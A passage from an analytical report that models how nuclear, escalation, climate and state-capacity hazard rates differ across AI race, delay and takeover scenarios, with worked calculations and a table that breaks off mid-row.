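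This calculation combines three medians, which may not match the opinions of any one expert. An expert at the 75th percentile, with a multiplier of 5.5, can't also have given the invasion a 25% chance, because 0.25 × 5.5 is more than 1 and the risk from worlds with an invasion would exceed the total risk. That expert must have thought an invasion at most about 18% likely. At least a quarter of the experts thought an invasion would leave the risk unchanged or lower it, and for them this event gives no reason to separate the scenarios.

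The calculation also assumes that the scenarios differ only in the chance of an invasion of Taiwan. A race might affect Russia and NATO as well, but that would matter less, despite the larger multiplier, because fighting between Russia and the United States is rare. Doubling the 5% chance of such fighting would raise the overall risk from 5% to only 5.5%, while doubling the chance of an invasion of Taiwan would raise it to 6.7%.

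The chosen probabilities must also average to the overall 25%. Chances of 40% and 10% do so only if races make up half of all futures. In the earlier illustration, race worlds, including those that end in takeover, have a probability of 70%. If the chance of an invasion in the remaining worlds stays at 10%, the chance in a race has to drop to 31%, which lowers the nuclear risk in a race from 6.0% to 5.4%.

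A different answer from the same survey provides another check. The experts attributed a possible catastrophe fairly evenly to five rivalries, including the one between China and the United States. But in the calculation, an invasion adds 6.7 percentage points of risk in a quarter of worlds, which averages 1.7 points, or a third of the total risk. If conflict between China and the United States accounts for only a fifth of the total, or one point, the risk can be no higher than 8% with an invasion and no lower than 4% without one. At those limits, the risk would be 5.6% in the race and 4.4% in the cooperative delay.

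The medians may be inconsistent with each other, or experts may see an invasion as a sign of a generally more dangerous world, in which Russia or North Korea might also take risks. For this kind of reason, Williams and colleagues warn against reading the multipliers as causal. The multipliers can still be used to set a scenario's hazard rate if the scenario involves that wider disorder. But an AI race could make an invasion more likely without making Korea more dangerous, so 5.6% and 4.4% may be the better pair.

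### How an AI race could lead to war

The conversion requires a reason to think a race makes war more likely. Rendall and colleagues offer several and also report the best objections.

One way AI could raise the nuclear hazard rate is through preventive war. States have attacked rivals they feared were about to gain a decisive advantage. AI could produce the same fear, especially if one side's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race would also raise the stakes in a dispute over the island that could already lead to war.

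There are good reasons to doubt that leaders would act on this fear. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack on data centres might not destroy a rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. Still, the United States was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and it might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead.

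A leader who thinks AI matters a great deal may still doubt that it will decide who rules the world, and this doubt makes preventive war less likely. Strong evidence of an intelligence explosion could remove the doubt within months. Preventive war is therefore unlikely in the early years of a race, but the danger could grow quickly near the end. According to Rendall and colleagues, China also doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the present competition may be less of a race than American politicians suppose.

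AI might also threaten *second-strike forces*, the submarines and mobile launchers that let a country retaliate after a surprise attack. If AI could find them, or help build a missile defence that stopped any missiles that survived the attack, a country might fear being disarmed and launch early in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks such attempts could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect spies to make any technical lead short-lived. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to fire.

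The survey somewhat supports Fearon's side. When Williams and colleagues asked what would happen if ballistic missile submarines became easier to detect, the median respondent left the forecast unchanged. But most respondents in 2024 were presumably imagining better sensors, not a rival with superintelligence.

Faster decisions are also dangerous in more ordinary circumstances. Leaders who are short of time in a crisis may be tempted to let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision, and a weaker state that was losing ground might be drawn to the idea. Several governments have said they won't do this, but Perry World House notes that they have made no formal commitments. An adversary could also trick an AI adviser, or a secret cyberattack could leave a country confident in forces that its enemy had already compromised.

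Perry World House adds that the effects of military AI depend more on organisations than on any one model. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, which delays both the benefits and the dangers. In a short race, this would hold the hazard rate closer to today's level than the pace of AI research suggests.

AI could even make relations between nuclear powers safer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, whom Rendall and colleagues also cite, argues that faster progress towards AGI could increase strategic stability. An AI system without panic or pride might interpret an ambiguous radar signal better than a tired officer. AI might also help states make binding promises, and faster growth might leave them less to fight over.

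Nobody has measured these effects. On balance, a race probably raises the nuclear hazard rate, because the most direct dangers come from fear and haste, and many of the benefits depend on rivals trusting the same information. The increase is probably modest for most of a race but could be large in its last few years.

### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

A war between other parties could also escalate into a war between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether the catastrophic risk from civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts might be within a factor of ten of the risk from great-power conflict. They set out two models of escalation.

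Their first model follows a single conflict step by step. The risk of a great-power war is

rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers get involved on opposing sides × chance that their involvement escalates × (1 − chance that they de-escalate)

In their second model, smaller wars worsen relations in general, and the great powers then come to blows over something else:

instability effect × baseline rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a great-power war

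The instability effect multiplies the hazard of great-power war. A value of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference, and a value above 1 means that they make great-power war more likely. The war in Ukraine could make it more likely even if the war never spreads, for example because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have used it to share military technology.

Kempkey and colleagues decline to estimate the risk of great-power war, so they do not compare the two kinds of conflict numerically. When they call an increase in a factor "likely", they are fairly confident about its direction but make no claim about its size. They think AI will probably raise the risks in both models through autonomous weapons that hit the wrong target, fake news during a crisis and shorter decision times. They accept that proxy wars could have only a small effect.

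The main evidence against them is the Cold War, when the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of conflicts but never went to war with each other. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to crisis management, not to a lack of danger. They cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally. The commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating in about 41% of those cases.

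In the first model, a small decline in crisis management can double the number of wars. If leaders defuse 98% of dangerous confrontations instead of 99%, the share that end in war rises from 1% to 2%. We can't tell from the historical record which rate is right, because forty proxy wars without a superpower war are statistically compatible with a risk as high as 7% per proxy war.

When comparing AI scenarios, it is useful to distinguish the supply of weapons from the behaviour of the great powers. Cheap AI-guided drones will spread to small wars in both a technical delay and a race, so the chance of an accidental clash may rise in either scenario. A verified agreement mainly improves the last factor in the first model, because governments that inspect each other's data centres have people to call in a crisis. Both models stop at great-power war, so a modeller who wants a nuclear rate still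 has to multiply by the chance that such a war becomes a nuclear catastrophe.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In 2026 an AI error brought the American military close to boarding a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and date the incident to the spring, during the war with Iran.

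Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises CNN's account, based on four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into an intelligence report that looked like any other and circulated within the military.

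Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so the public account rests on unnamed sources.

The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a Special Operations Command analyst caught the error. That looks like a misreading, since the article later says the analyst had used the chatbot. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says, as Schuler does, that officials found the error, and adds that the ship continued on its voyage.

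One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, the two countries to let the clash grow into a war, and the war to become nuclear.

As a rough calculation, suppose errors like this one lead to a planned boarding once a year, one in ten planned boardings goes ahead, one boarding in a hundred leads to war, and one such war in twenty becomes a nuclear catastrophe. This path then adds 0.005% a year, about a fiftieth of the experts' baseline. If each of the last three chances were three times as high, it would add 0.135%, more than half the baseline. Which result is closer to the truth depends on how likely China was to retaliate and how far a clash would have spread, and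 neither can be inferred from the incident.

One such error in one year is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from once in 40 years to more than five times a year. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, so the frequency is probably towards the higher end. But if many such errors have happened without a war, each was probably less dangerous than this one sounds.

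The Cold War offers a much larger sample, but it has the same difficulty. Kempkey and colleagues report that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. None led to war. Eight years without war make a yearly war rate above about 31% very unlikely, but that limit would be the same had there been no false alarms. To learn more from the alarms, an analyst would have to know how close each one came to causing a launch.

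A near miss may also make the world safer by frightening people into fixing problems. Williams and colleagues asked respondents how an accidental nuclear detonation before 2030 would change their forecasts. The median answer in both groups was no change, and about 15% of respondents would lower their forecast because the accident might serve as a wake-up call.

The incident is more useful as evidence of how a race could raise the rate. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a strategy to become an "AI-first" force, and officials told CNN that the United States could not risk falling behind China. Schuler reports that the military has no single standard for verifying the output of its AI tools. In this kind of competition, analysts get powerful tools before their commanders have worked out how to check the results. In a technical delay, the same chatbots would still make mistakes, but armed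 forces would have longer to learn to catch them.

### Nuclear rates by scenario

The hazard in the table is a nuclear catastrophe as Williams and colleagues define it. Each multiplier applies to the pooled baseline, which is 0.24% a year for the experts and 0.048% a year for the superforecasters. The multipliers are judgements guided by the Taiwan calculation.

| Scenario | Central multiplier | Range | Rate, experts' baseline | Rate, superforecasters' baseline |
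|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, humans keep control | 1.1 | 0.9–1.4 | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Early AI without a race | 0.9 | 0.6–1.1 | 0.22% | 0.04% |
| Delay by verified agreement | 0.6 | 0.4–1.0 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Delay by technical limits | 0.9 | 0.7–1.2 | 0.22% | 0.04% |
| Delay by war or economic disruption | 1.5 | 0.8–2.3 | 0.36% | 0.07% |
| Takeover after a race | 1.2 | 0.9–1.6 | 0.29% | 0.06% |

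The multiplier for a race is only 1.1 because the baseline, the experts' forecast, already includes the possibility of a race. If race worlds, with or without a takeover, have a probability of 70%, their average multiplier can't exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.4, even if every other scenario has no nuclear risk. Anyone who thinks a race is three times as dangerous as the baseline must think either that a race is unlikely or that the baseline is too low. The bottom of the range, 0.9, allows for AI making crises easier to manage.

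An invasion chance of 10% gives a multiplier of 0.8 for a verified agreement. The median expert in the survey thought that a secure crisis communications network between all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by a quarter. If the contacts that come with a verified agreement cut the risk as much, the multiplier would fall to 0.6. It would fall to 0.4, the bottom of the range, if governments also adopted the other five policies in the survey, which include a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems. The median expert thought that all six policies together would halve the risk.

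A technical delay reduces the pressure of a race but leaves existing disputes in place. Its multiplier of 0.9 corresponds to a chance of a Taiwan invasion between 10%, the figure for a cooperative delay, and 25%, the overall figure. The figure for disruption is based on the assumption that half of such delays follow an invasion, with a multiplier of 2, and that the other half have economic causes and resemble a technical delay. The figure for takeover is slightly higher than the one for a race because a government that is careless with one kind of AI may also be careless with the kind that advises its generals.

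The central multipliers average 1.09 under the illustrative scenario probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, with equal weight on the three kinds of delay. The small excess over 1 is a reasonable allowance for the deterioration since 2024.

During a race, the rate should probably rise over time, since the motive for preventive war gets stronger as one side nears a decisive lead. A 15-year race could have an annual rate of 0.16% for the first twelve years and 0.65% for the last three. The total risk is about the same as at a constant 0.26%, but half of it falls in the last three years.

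To see what the separate rates change, consider a programme that sets up the crisis communications network and cuts the rate by a quarter for the whole exposure window. On the experts' baseline it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Pooled rate | Scenario-specific rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race, 15 years | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Delay by verified agreement, 50 years | 2.7 | 1.6 |
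| Delay by war or economic disruption, 50 years | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The pooled rate is good enough for the race but much less accurate for the delays, where it overstates the programme's effect by about two thirds in one case and understates it by almost a third in the other. A modeller who has time to improve only one set of nuclear rates should therefore improve the rates for the delays.

The programme's chance of success matters too. The median expert gave the network a 15% chance of adoption, rising to 25% if a nonprofit team had $500 million to spend on it. That means spending the money would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 × 25% × 5%, or about 0.125 percentage points. At 10 million deaths per catastrophe, this would save 12,500 lives on average, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' medians give about 1,200 lives, at more than $400,000 each. Both estimates average over all AI scenarios,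 but the chance of adoption surely varies between them, because the network requires every nuclear-armed state to take part. Many of those states would already be talking under a verified agreement, while $500 million might not persuade even two of them to join during a hostile race.

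## Climate damage and the capacity of states to limit harm

Climate damage builds up over time, whereas a modeller can treat the risk of nuclear war as a separate draw each year. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the temperature depends on everything people have emitted so far, and one year's emissions add little to the total. Two AI scenarios that split in 2027 will therefore have almost the same climate for years afterwards, however different their politics.

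### A rate that rises with the temperature

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising by 0.27°C a decade. Their central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.45°C, so

warming from carbon dioxide = 0.45°C × (billions of tonnes emitted ÷ 1,000)

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for the year. That adds about 0.02°C. (Most of the remaining warming comes from other gases, and from cleaner air, which reflects less sunlight.)

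To assign a hazard rate to climate damage, the modeller has to pick an event, such as harvests failing on several continents at once. Such events presumably become more likely as the planet warms, though nobody knows how fast. Suppose the yearly rate doubles with each extra degree, and the planet keeps warming by 0.27°C a decade. Then 6% of the next century's climate risk falls in the first 15 years, and 28% in the first 50. With a constant rate, the shares would be 15% and 50%. If the rate doubles with every half degree, they drop to 2% and 13%.

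Dividing Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the century by a hundred to get an annual rate overstates the climate risk before the AI transition. The overstatement is largest in a race scenario, where the time before the transition is shortest.

The scenarios might also differ in emissions. Suppose emissions stay flat in one world and fall linearly to zero over 50 years in another. The temperature gap grows with the square of time, from 0.04°C after 15 years to 0.49°C after 50. The table uses the doubling per degree and spreads Ord's 1 in 1,000 along the rising curve. His figure is for existential catastrophe, so it already includes the severity factor.

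| Scenario | Average climate rate over the window (2026 = 1) | Existential risk, rising rate | Existential risk, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or takeover, 15 years | 1.15 | 0.006% | 0.015% |
| Delay, 50 years, emissions fall to zero | 1.45 | 0.025% | 0.05% |
| Delay, 50 years, emissions stay flat | 1.66 | 0.028% | 0.05% |

Even complete success in cutting emissions lowers the risk during the delay by only about an eighth, because most of the benefit comes near the end of the delay or after it.

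The planet's sensitivity to carbon dioxide matters more than this. Forster and colleagues estimate that the world can emit another 1,050 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 and have an even chance of staying below 2°C. The figure is 690 billion for an 83% chance and 1,800 billion for a 17% chance. At today's emissions, those budgets would last 24, 16 and 42 years. But the planet's sensitivity is the same in every AI scenario, so it is not a reason to use separate hazard rates.

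### How much AI adds and saves

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, a little over 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). The agency expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030 and between 940 and 1,640 in 2035, depending on how fast AI spreads and how efficient it becomes.

Generating that electricity emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of global emissions from burning fuel, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. The agency's latest central projection is around 350 million tonnes in 2035. With rapid adoption of AI, the figure could reach 500 million, according to the energy magazine RiEnergia.

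AI could also reduce emissions, for instance by finding methane leaks or running heating systems more efficiently. The IEA estimates that existing applications could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if they were widely adopted, four times what data centres would emit in its central projection. It adds that nothing currently under way would bring about such wide adoption, and that cheap self-driving cars could offset some of the reduction by drawing people away from public transport.

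Faster economic growth works in the other direction. The IEA estimates that an AI boom could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 0.9% to 2.6%. (Its executive summary gives 1% to 4%, which looks more like the estimated range for GDP.)

The calculation below uses the formula to convert these changes into temperatures. It assumes that each change builds up steadily from 2025 to 2035 and that extra energy demand raises fossil emissions in proportion. The crisis row uses the 5.7% fall in fossil emissions in 2020, the largest in CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), and assumes that it lasts for ten years.

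| Change over ten years | Carbon dioxide, billion tonnes | Temperature in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, central projection | 2.7 | +0.001°C |
| Data centres, rapid AI adoption | 3.4 | +0.002°C |
| Faster growth, top of the IEA's range | 5 | +0.002°C |
| Wide use of existing AI applications | −7 | −0.003°C |
| A crisis as deep as COVID-19, lasting ten years | −22 | −0.01°C |
| All human emissions at the 2026 rate | 433 | +0.19°C |

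The IEA warns that such estimates differ too much in scope and certainty to be added up into a net effect. Adding them anyway gives a rough upper limit, which is reassuringly small. A world with rapid AI adoption, the fastest growth and no savings would be warmer in 2035 than one with ordinary data centres, all the savings and no extra growth, but only by about 0.006°C, which is the amount the planet now warms in eleven weeks.

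The crisis row is relevant to a delay caused by war or economic disruption. Past crises have had short-lived effects on emissions. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, notes that fossil emissions began rising again after each earlier downturn and generally reached new highs.

### Growth, adaptation and geoengineering

The IEA bases its growth figures on AI raising world GDP by 1.3% to 3.8% by 2035, which is far from transformative. The agency also mentions a scenario from the economists Korinek and Suh in which human-level AI brings growth of 18% a year. If that made emissions rise by 10% a year for ten years, the world would emit 330 billion tonnes more than at the present rate and be 0.15°C warmer. Under the earlier assumption, this extra warming would raise the climate hazard rate by only about a tenth.

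It's also an extreme case. Emissions would have to reach 2.6 times today's level, and makers of gas turbines and transformers already struggle to keep up with orders. An economy growing that fast might build solar panels and reactors just as quickly. Rapid growth could therefore increase or reduce warming, and the effect would be small for most of a 15-year race.

Adaptation can make scenarios diverge sooner, because it changes how much harm a given temperature does. A heatwave kills fewer people in a city with air conditioning and working power lines, and a drought does less damage where farmers had a good seasonal forecast. In a race or a calm technical delay, growth and better forecasting could help within a few years, whereas a war or a depression would take away the money for adaptation.

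AI forecasts still need measurements, but Forster and colleagues report that many countries have cut back ground-based monitoring, especially weather balloons, and that funding and political decisions threaten several planned satellites. They also cite a finding that only 13.4% of the world's land meets the official standard for monitoring yearly rainfall.

The fastest route is solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight back into space. The leading proposal is *stratospheric aerosol injection*, in which aircraft spread fine particles high in the atmosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had the same basic effect, cooling the planet by about half a degree for a year or so. No plausible change in AI's electricity use would affect global temperature nearly as much.

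Who would deploy geoengineering, and on whose authority, probably depends on relations between the great powers. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind. The Planetary Security Initiative's *From a climate tool to an instrument of power* (2026) summarises a French report that links the growing role of private investors to a wider ideology of technological acceleration. A lone billionaire seems less likely to deploy geoengineering than a government, since the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that a researcher concluded rogue players are unlikely to take control of the global temperature.

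The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) finds that international law weighs against solar geoengineering. This offers some restraint, but a government in a hostile race might ignore it. A state facing failed harvests might start solar geoengineering alone, and a rival might then blame it for the next failed monsoon. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers four scenarios for 2036 that officials can use to test their rules against different political and commercial conditions.

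A hazard model can easily misplace two effects of geoengineering. Disputes over it raise tension between great powers, so they belong in the nuclear rate. The cooling belongs in the climate rate, but it lasts only as long as the flights continue. If spraying had hidden half a degree of warming and a war grounded the aircraft, most of that warming would return within a few years, rather than the 18 or so it would otherwise have taken. The survivors of the war would then face a second disaster caused by the first, which is a reason to give war a higher severity factor in such a world.

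### When one climate rate is good enough

For most purposes, a modeller can use the same climate hazard rate in every AI scenario, provided that it rises from year to year, and spend the effort on other inputs. Over 15 or 20 years, the differences in emissions between scenarios are too small to matter. They also matter little over 50 years if the model is mainly about pandemics or nuclear war, because climate contributes little to the total risk.

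Using a separate climate damage curve for each scenario is worthwhile when the delay is long and climate policy depends on the scenario. The French institute Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* cites a United Nations forecast that warming could peak anywhere between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. A treaty world and a world of trade blocs could plausibly end up at different ends of that range. If tension is high, it is also worth adding a separate branch for the small chance of unilateral geoengineering.

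AI timelines affect the choice between climate programmes more than they affect the climate rate. Suppose a programme cut global emissions by a tenth, starting now. After 15 years the planet would be 0.03°C cooler than otherwise, and the average climate rate over those years would be about 1% lower. Adaptation that prevented a tenth of climate disasters from the start would lower the rate ten times as much over the same period. Cutting emissions would still help later, if humans are in charge then and haven't found a cheaper way to remove the carbon.

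### What the severity factor contains

The scenarios may differ more in how well governments cope with a catastrophe than in the weather. To see where governments matter, it helps to split the severity factor (the chance that a catastrophe ruins humanity's prospects for good) into steps:

severity factor = chance that the damage spreads out of control × chance that civilisation then collapses × chance that it never recovers

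Each probability is conditional on the previous step. State capacity mainly affects the first two probabilities. Whether the survivors of a collapse eventually rebuild depends more on how many there are, what they know, and what soil and fuel they have left.

Some government measures, such as screening DNA orders or keeping a hotline open, lower the hazard rate instead. Whether a measure lowers the rate or the severity depends on how the modeller defined the hazard. The biological rates given earlier are for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so a health service lowers the rate if it stops an outbreak at 5,000 deaths, and the severity if it stops a worse one at two million. Counting the health service's full benefit under both headings would double its apparent value.

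### How AI reaches several hazards through the state

The idea that AI might endanger humanity by weakening institutions is older than the current models. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) maps connections between AI's effects and several risks. The effects are those on relations between states, between states and technology companies, and between states and citizens, as well as on cybersecurity and public information. The risks are nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, natural disasters and AI itself.

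Some of the links between AI and other risks affect a single hazard. Malicious use of AI raises the risk of engineered pathogens, and the electricity used for training adds to climate change. Other links affect several hazards. An arms race raises tension, which makes nuclear and biological weapons more tempting, and it diverts attention and money from every other danger. False information makes people less willing to accept vaccines or climate policy. It also polarises legislatures, which makes it harder for them to pass any law.

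Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen put no probabilities on these links and deliberately say little about AI's benefits, so their map can help identify links to study but can't show whether AI raises or lowers risk overall. Four years later, some links look stronger than others.

The direct link between AI and climate damage is the weakest. They cite an estimate that training one language model emitted 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which by the formula above warms the planet by about a ten-billionth of a degree. The whole industry's emissions warm it by thousandths of a degree. They called the biological link speculative. Since then, AI has matched top virologists on a written test, though novices benefited little from it in the one large laboratory trial.

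The cybersecurity link now has a documented example. In 2022 they tentatively judged that AI would favour attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used the company's coding tool to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations, including government agencies and chemical manufacturers. This shows that AI can run much of an attack, but only a few of the attacks succeeded, so it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the long run.

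One connection that the map lacks is competition for equipment, and it matters for repairing power grids.

### Detection, food, power and cooperation

If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier means the response starts with about an eleventh as many infections. AI can search sewage samples and clinic records for unusual patterns, but people still have to collect the samples, and someone with authority has to act on the alarm. Money for this is scarce. World Health Organization members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than first planned, after the United States announced that it was leaving. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Ord's observation that the annual budget of the treaty banning biological weapons was $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

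How many people survive a year without a harvest depends on food reserves. Harvests could fail if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight, or if extreme weather hit several farming regions at once. World grain stocks would last only months and are very unevenly spread, so survival would depend heavily on whether governments shared them or banned exports. AI could help plan rationing and find substitute crops, but it could do little about export bans, which are more likely among rivals than among states with a working agreement.

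**Grid repair** matters because water, hospitals and food storage all need electricity. The IEA says AI can help by spotting failing transformers before they break. It also warns that AI makes cyberattacks easier and more powerful, while a more digital grid gives attackers more ways in. Data centres are buying up power equipment. Gas turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, transformers are harder to get, and a few producers, notably in China, supply critical inputs for some of the technology. A conflict between the United States and China could therefore damage an American grid and cut off the supply of parts needed to repair it.

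**International bodies** make the other three work across borders. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement meant to speed up the sharing of information, drugs and vaccines. They left the hardest question, what countries get in return for handing over samples of dangerous pathogens, to a later annex, and governments could not sign the agreement until that annex was finished. The UN climate conference in November 2026 closed without agreeing its main decision, according to the University of Amsterdam. Adopting the pandemic agreement was some progress, but neither case suggests that governments would cooperate smoothly in an emergency.

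All four depend on officials who can use AI without being misled by it. Access to AI is now easy, at least in rich countries. In 2025 OpenAI offered its chatbot to American federal agencies for a dollar each for a year. Skill is harder to acquire. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest barrier to using more AI, and the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship showed what can happen when analysts use AI and nobody checks the output. Heavy use also makes a government dependent on its supplier, which was one of the worries on the 2022 map.

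| | Race | Delay | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak detection | Better tools, but little time to adopt them; rivals may hide outbreaks | Better with steady funding; worse after a war | Possibly excellent at first, then outside human control |
| Food reserves | More wealth to buy stocks; export bans more likely | Larger and shared under an agreement; depleted after a war | People may lose control of distribution |
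| Grid repair | Faster fault-finding, against more attacks and scarcer parts | Supply of parts catches up, unless trade breaks down | AI systems could restore the grid or keep it down |
| International bodies | Weaker, as each side guards its secrets | Stronger under a verified agreement; weakest after a war | Little influence once AI systems hold power |

The delay column combines two cases with opposite effects on the severity factor. A verified agreement probably lowers it more than any other scenario does, while a delay caused by war probably raises it most, and the same war would already have raised the nuclear rate. The effect of a race is unclear, because governments would have better tools and more money but would be rushed and have few allies. In a takeover scenario, the severity factor matters only to the people alive at the time.

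No survey like those on epidemics and nuclear war provides numbers for this table, so any multiplier on the severity factor is a guess. A modeller can at least keep the guesses consistent by using one shared multiplier for state capacity in each scenario, with small adjustments for each hazard. The severity factors for different hazards should mostly rise and fall together, because a government that can't distribute food after a nuclear war will probably also struggle to distribute vaccines in a pandemic.

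## Combining the hazards in one worked model

The scenarios, exposure windows and hazard rates fit into a single model small enough to check by hand. All of its inputs are illustrative, and the rates for the race and takeover scenarios are higher than the central estimates that the surveys support.

### The three-scenario model

To keep the first calculation short, suppose that any nuclear war destroys humanity's prospects (a severity factor of 1).

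1. Give each scenario a probability. Here a race has 40%, a delay 35% and a takeover 25%.
2. Give each scenario's future a value, assuming that no other catastrophe comes first. The values are 1 for the race, 1 for the delay and 0 for the takeover.
3. Set the exposure windows, which are 8, 25 and 5 years.
4. Set the yearly nuclear rates, which are 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.4%.
5. Multiply each rate by its number of years. This gives a nuclear risk of 3.2% in the race, 5.0% in the delay and 2.0% in the takeover.
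6. Multiply each risk by the scenario's probability and value, and add up the results.

The total is the *value-weighted nuclear risk*, the chance that a nuclear war destroys a future that would otherwise have been good. To get the pooled answer, the modeller averages the three rates, weighted by scenario probability, which gives 0.33% a year, and repeats steps 5 and 6 with that rate in every scenario.

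| | Race | Delay | Takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk, separate rates | 3.2% | 5.0% | 2.0% | |
| Contribution to the total | 1.28% | 1.75% | 0 | 3.03% |
| Nuclear risk, pooled rate | 2.64% | 8.25% | 1.65% | |
| Contribution to the total | 1.06% | 2.89% | 0 | 3.94% |

The pooled rate overstates the risk by 30%. (Rate times years is a shortcut that ignores compounding. The exact figures are 2.97% and 3.82%, and the overstatement is 29%.)

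About a third of the error comes from the takeover scenario, whose high rate pulls up the average. Leaving that scenario out of the average lowers the pooled rate to 0.307% and the answer to 3.66%. The rest arises because most of the years are in the delay rather than in the race, where the rate is high. A single rate of 0.254% would give the right total, but a modeller can only find it by first doing the calculation with separate rates.

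Applying the same steps to the biological hazard, with rates of 0.6%, 0.2% and 0.6%, gives a value-weighted risk of 3.67%. The pooled rate of 0.46% gives 5.50%, which is 50% too high. The error is larger than in the nuclear case because the rates differ threefold instead of twofold.

Both errors are overstatements because the delay in this example is peaceful. Suppose instead that hostility causes the delay, perhaps through a blockade of chip supplies, and that the nuclear rate during it is 0.5%. The true value-weighted risk rises to 5.66%. The pooled rate becomes 0.435%, which gives an estimate of 5.20%, so pooling understates the risk by 8%. The error changes sign when the nuclear rate during the delay passes 0.4%, where all three rates are equal and pooling causes no error.

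Pooling the rates also reverses the ranking of the two hazards in the hostile delay. Nuclear war is the larger risk with separate rates, at 5.66% against 3.67% for the biological risk, but the smaller one with pooled rates, at 5.20% against 5.50%. Hostility might also raise the biological rate during the delay, say from 0.2% to 0.3%, but the pooled ranking would still be wrong.

If peaceful and hostile delays are equally likely, their average nuclear rate is 0.35%. Using this pooled rate gives a total of 4.57%, which is close to the true total of 4.34% because two errors nearly cancel. The totals will not agree this closely for a programme that works only in peaceful delays, such as one that depends on inspections.

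The next step is to add severity factors, the chance that a war permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the first nuclear case, with the peaceful delay, suppose this chance is 5% in the race and 2% in the delay, where governments have had longer to prepare. The race then contributes 1.28% × 5%, or 0.064%, and the delay 1.75% × 2%, or 0.035%, for a total risk of permanent ruin of 0.099%. The race accounts for about 65% of this risk, compared with 42% of the risk of war. With the pooled rate, its share of the risk of ruin would be only 48%, and a funder might wrongly conclude that the two scenarios deserve about equal attention.

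For climate damage, the rising curve described earlier gives an existential risk of 0.003% over the 8-year race and 0.011% over the 25-year delay. The value-weighted total is 0.005%, a twentieth of the nuclear figure.

### Shared causes

In the race scenario, nuclear war has a 3.2% chance and a large epidemic has a 4.8% chance. If they are independent within that scenario, both happen in 0.15% of races and at least one happens in 7.85%.

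Nuclear safety engineers have good reason to distrust this kind of multiplication. Suppose a reactor has two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But a flood or a repeated maintenance mistake can disable both, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from such shared causes, both fail about one time in 900. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami knocked out most of the plant's backup generators.

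A breakdown in relations between the great powers could be a common cause of nuclear war and epidemics. It makes war more likely and stops governments from sharing outbreak data or policing DNA orders together. The next table splits the race scenario by whether relations break down, with rates that still average 0.4% for nuclear war and 0.6% for epidemics.

| | Share of races | Nuclear rate | Biological rate |
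|---|---|---|---|
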